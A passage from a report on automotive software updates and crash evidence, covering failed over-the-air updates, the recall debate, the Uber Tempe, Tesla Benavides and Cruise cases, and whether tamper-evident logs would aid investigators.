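Stellantis withdrew the update, but many cars had already downloaded it. The company told owners to ignore the installation prompt or, if they had already installed the update, to avoid the hybrid and electric modes. It sent a correction within a few days and later recalled about 24,000 Wranglers. The repair was a new release, and there is no public evidence that the cars could revert to the previous version on their own.

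| Failed update | Staged release | Checks before wide use | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2021 | Confined the fault to the test programme | Missed the communication fault | Worked: return to 10.2, then a corrected release |
| Rivian, November 2023 | Cancelled after about 3 per cent of the fleet | Failed: Rivian sent an untested build | Failed: a restart did not help |
| Jeep, October 2025 | Did not stop the update from reaching many owners | Missed a fault that appeared while driving | New release; no public evidence of a return to the old one |

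It isn't clear from the public accounts whether Stellantis released the update in stages. If it did, the stages were too short or the monitoring too slow to catch a fault that took time to appear. Surprisingly, an update that owners associated with the infotainment system could affect the car's power. Manufacturers should test how an update to one computer affects the others, particularly those that move or stop the car.

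Owners helped expose all three faults because the effects were obvious: the car braked, the screen went dark or the power failed. They would have found it much harder to spot the problem with a release like S-317 in the invented case, because a driver who sees the car brake late for one pedestrian can't easily tell that it would have braked earlier a month before.

### Is a wireless repair a "recall"?

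Carmakers and regulators disagree about whether to call these repairs recalls. In September 2021 Tesla sent an update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, without filing a recall notice. NHTSA wrote to the company on 12 October to ask why, and said that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any wireless update that addresses a safety defect. Tesla recalled version 10.3 less than three weeks later.

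Musk objected to the word "recall" again in February 2023, when Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta. He called it "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for a wireless update. His objection has some merit, because most people think of a recall as a trip to a workshop. An owner who receives several notices that require no action might ignore the next one, even if it concerns a faulty airbag. Headlines about recalls may also make a company that repairs its cars promptly look worse than one that leaves a fault alone. A company that dislikes the publicity could be tempted to describe a safety repair as a routine improvement.

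NHTSA holds that whether a defect requires a recall depends on the safety risk, not on how the company delivers the repair. The car was unsafe before the update, and its owner should know that. A wireless repair can also fail, be delayed for weeks if the car has no signal, or require the owner to switch part of it on, as in Tesla's Autopilot recall.

The Waymo recalls are a good argument for keeping the legal duty to file recalls. Waymo had no outside owners to notify, and it had already installed the repair when it filed the school bus recall. The filing still put the faulty release, the change in prediction method and the dates of the fix on public record, and it gave NHTSA a remedy to examine a year later. Without the recall, outsiders might never have heard of the August release, as with many others.

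The report a manufacturer files with NHTSA matters more than whether the repair is called a "recall". NHTSA could let manufacturers tell owners that "a safety defect has been repaired by a software update", which is easier to understand, but it should still require the same report.

### What the filings leave out

An investigator with only the recall filings would know a good deal about some faults but very little about the software. None of the Waymo filings described here contains a hash, and only the one on school buses describes a specific change in how the software works, without identifying a model or giving a threshold. NHTSA could fix much of this by adding two fields to its form, one for the hashes of the affected releases and one for those of the corrected release, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

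The filings also seldom explain why the company's tests missed the fault. Waymo's chronologies give the dates and decisions of committee meetings, but not the test results the committees saw or the names of those who approved the original release. For the school bus fault, it would be useful to know whether anyone had tested the new prediction method with stopped school buses. A company's internal log could include this information, but companies do not have to disclose it in a recall report.

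Recalls are a poor guide to how often updates go wrong. They include only defects that somebody noticed and the company or NHTSA considered a safety risk. The Rivian failure got attention because screens went dark in customers' cars, but a company can fix a subtle change in braking in the next release without anyone outside the company noticing. A company with good monitoring may also report more defects than a careless one, so a long list of recalls could indicate either bad software or honest reporting. Waymo, for example, found the first known school bus incident through its own monitoring.

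There is also no public count of successful updates to compare with the failures. Two bad releases in a year would be 4 per cent of 50 releases but only 0.2 per cent of 1,000. Manufacturers know how many releases they send, how many cars install them and how many return to an earlier version. If they reported those three numbers each year, outsiders could calculate a failure rate.

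## What crash investigations and court cases show

A recall report starts from a fault the company has already identified, but after a serious crash, people outside the company may have to find the fault themselves, using records the company would sometimes prefer they didn't have. Three American cases show how much can depend on who holds those records. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, in 2019 a Tesla crash in Florida led to a long dispute over missing data, and in 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

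The cases are famous because people were killed or badly hurt and, in two of them, also because of a dispute over the evidence. They are a poor guide to how often records fail, because a case may never make the news if the company hands over everything in the first week, and outsiders may not know a missing file existed if nobody finds it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its own automated driving system in Tempe, Arizona, in a modified Volvo XC90. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

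NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds, mostly from Uber's data. The company gave investigators a dataset covering the whole 39-minute trip on public roads and played back the sensor data at their request. Volvo's own control modules had kept 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the investigators confirmed that the car's movements matched in both sources. They then produced a timeline of what the software had made of the woman:

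| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
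| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the woman's path without using her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and never detected that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

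The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but its settings kept it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It didn't alert the operator at the start of that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, as it did in Tempe 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The company in the invented case raised its braking threshold for a similar reason.

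When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, removing only the delay would have made little difference, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it couldn't avoid. If Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften a collision, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39, because the braking force would have built up too slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on that build-up from 5 to 20. With all three changes, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. A record that listed the one-second delay but not the other two settings would have misled an investigator about the delay's effect.

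Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it suggests that switching off Volvo's braking greatly affected the outcome.

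Records from outside Uber helped establish what the operator was doing. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the system. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes before the crash. Police obtained records from video-streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

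The reconstruction relied heavily on Uber's honesty. Volvo's modules could confirm the car's speed, but they did not record the classifications, which were central to the technical findings. There is no sign that Uber changed the classifications, and a company would be unlikely to invent data so damaging to itself. The same method would have been much less reliable with a less cooperative company.

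The software version is slightly uncertain because the final report gives it as 2018.071.3pl, ending in a letter, while NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives it as 2018.071.3p1, ending in a digit. The difference is probably a typing error, but a hash would have removed the doubt. If "071" means the 71st day of the year, which is only a guess, the software dated from 12 March and was six days old when the car crashed. The *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't compare it with the previous version, so a reader can't tell whether any of the faults were new.

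At the NTSB's request, Uber ran a later version of its software, from September 2018, on the crash data. Uber reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained many changes, so the test doesn't show which made the difference. The *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber had already planned some of its changes before the crash. Dated entries in a log that Uber couldn't rewrite would have let the investigators check when those changes were planned.

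Uber's managers sometimes watched videos of their operators to check that they were following the rules, but they kept a record only when they found a violation. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nobody can tell whether that was a lot, because there is no record of how many videos the managers watched.

### Benavides v. Tesla

US law bars people from using an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Injured people and their families therefore need to get the underlying records themselves, which can take years.

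On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car's systems detected and what they told the car to do. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how long it took the plaintiffs, Angulo and a representative of Benavides Leon's estate, to get this one:

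| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car crashes and sends the snapshot to Tesla |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin asking Tesla for crash data and the video |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no more log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| 30 October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers; the plaintiffs' experts later recover the whole snapshot and find that the car had sent it to Tesla |
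| 14 April 2025 | The judge orders Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs |

Tesla said it had searched its servers in good faith. It normally finds a snapshot by looking up an identifier for the car's Autopilot computer or for the trip. It found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs but neither identifier, and concluded that the snapshot had never arrived. It called this a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one, in circumstances it had never faced before.

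The plaintiffs believed that Tesla had known about the snapshot all along. They alleged that someone at the company had tried to delete it from the servers, and that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for it and had tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They also complained that some of the data Tesla handed over was in an unusable format.

Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video, including legal and expert fees. Bloom refused to punish Tesla by declaring it liable, partly because the plaintiffs had all the data three months before the trial was due to begin.

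FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a Washington Post account of a meeting between the plaintiffs' lawyers and a hacker. Within minutes, the hacker found the key data in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. The data were marked for deletion, but software often clears files automatically after uploading them, so this alone doesn't show that anybody meant to hide them.

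Both sides used the car's records at the trial or in preparing for it. The plaintiffs said the logs would prove the radar had detected the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds of travel at 62 mph. Tesla (2025) pointed out in its post-trial motion that the car gave McGee one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. One warned him that cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator. Better data could establish what the car detected and what the driver did, but the jury still had to decide whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently.

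On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla argues that the dispute over the data made the trial unfair. Three witnesses testified only about that dispute, which the judge later ruled irrelevant to punitive damages. She still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed it knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla also quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up". We can't know what the jurors thought, but if she was right, the failed search of a server may have cost Tesla far more in damages than the crash did.

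Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July several outside parties filed briefs supporting the company, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and three state attorneys general. The states want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $127 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July.

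Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly states that the trial judge in this case, Bloom, punished Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. That order came from a different judge, Michael A. Robinson, in a separate Florida lawsuit over a death, as Electrek had reported earlier. Bloom considered the accusation of wilful misconduct and rejected it.

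### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's software didn't detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had a video that showed all of this. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what the company told NHTSA. In a video call the next morning, Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical problems prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which was supposed to cover what happened before, during and after the crash, and again left out the dragging.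 It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written report, and a further report ten days after the crash didn't mention the dragging either.

Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that Cruise agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan for improving its crash reporting. California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

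Prosecutors also charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede or influence a federal investigation. The company admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The government will not pursue the charge if Cruise keeps to the agreement for three years. Prosecutors took into account that Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and parted with the employees it held responsible.

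The two financial penalties total $2 million, less than 1 per cent of the verdict against Tesla. Losing the licence was surely the more serious punishment for a company owned by General Motors.

### Would a tamper-evident log have helped?

Investigators can face three problems with records: nobody made them, only one party holds them, or the holder doesn't disclose what they contain. A tamper-evident log can help with the second problem but does little about the other two.

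An immutable log could not have supplied the missing figures on Uber's video checks. Uber would have needed to require managers to record every check, including those that found nothing wrong. The same applies to software tests, because an investigator can't tell how thoroughly a company tested if it logs only the tests that fail.

An immutable log would have made Uber's classification data more trustworthy. If the car had sent a hash of its driving log to an outside party at the time of the crash, the NTSB could have checked that Uber's playback used the original data. Investigators would still have needed Uber's help to interpret the data.

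A log might have shortened the Tesla dispute more than any of the others. The car could have logged the snapshot's hash when it sent the file, and Tesla's server could have logged the same hash on receiving it, with an outside party keeping the roots of both logs. Tesla could then have searched for the hash when its usual identifiers failed, and the plaintiffs could have shown much sooner that the file had arrived. A log of deletions, with the person or program responsible for each, might also have settled whether anybody had tried to destroy the file. If Tesla's account is true, that log would have protected the company from a damaging accusation.

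But someone still has to examine the log. The police had the car's copy of the snapshot until August 2024, and nobody recovered it until the plaintiffs' experts examined it. Tesla had the other copy and told the court it didn't exist.

An immutable log would not have prevented the omission in Cruise's written report. Nobody altered the video, and NHTSA had a copy within a day. The log would have preserved the report as Cruise filed it, as it would any false or incomplete entry. A list of movements generated by the car and attached to the report would have helped more. It would have shown that the car stopped after the impact, moved another 20 feet and stopped again, making the omission obvious to anyone who compared the list with the report.

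Better custody rules would probably help investigators more than better cryptography. After a fatal or very serious crash, an independent body could copy the car's storage within a few days and record the hash of the copy. The company would have to list every file it had received from the car and supply any software or explanations needed to read them. This would cost money. The copies would also contain private information about drivers and passers-by, so access would need strict limits. The UN's rules on recorders for automated driving encourage prompt access by authorities, but they don't cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot.

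### A 2026 inquiry into an update

None of the three cases was mainly about a recent update. In *Benavides*, for example, the plaintiffs objected to how Tesla had designed Autopilot, how it monitored drivers and what it warned them about. The strongest recent example of an inquiry into an update is the recall query that NHTSA opened in November 2026, as Claims Journal reported, into whether Waymo's repair for its school bus fault had worked. (Electrek also mentions an inquiry into 3.2 million Teslas, but doesn't connect it to a particular release.)

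In the Waymo inquiry, a car's software version could show why it made an illegal pass. The pass would point to a delivery problem if the car had missed the update. If the car had the new software, the pass would suggest that the repair was inadequate or that a later release had undone it. NHTSA should ask for each car's configuration at the time of each incident, including hashes, and for the releases immediately before and after the repair.

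Waymo holds nearly all of these records, as Uber did in Tempe. NHTSA has one useful outside source, the Austin school district. It could check Waymo's reports against the district's to see whether the company left out any incidents, but only Waymo could supply the software version for each one.
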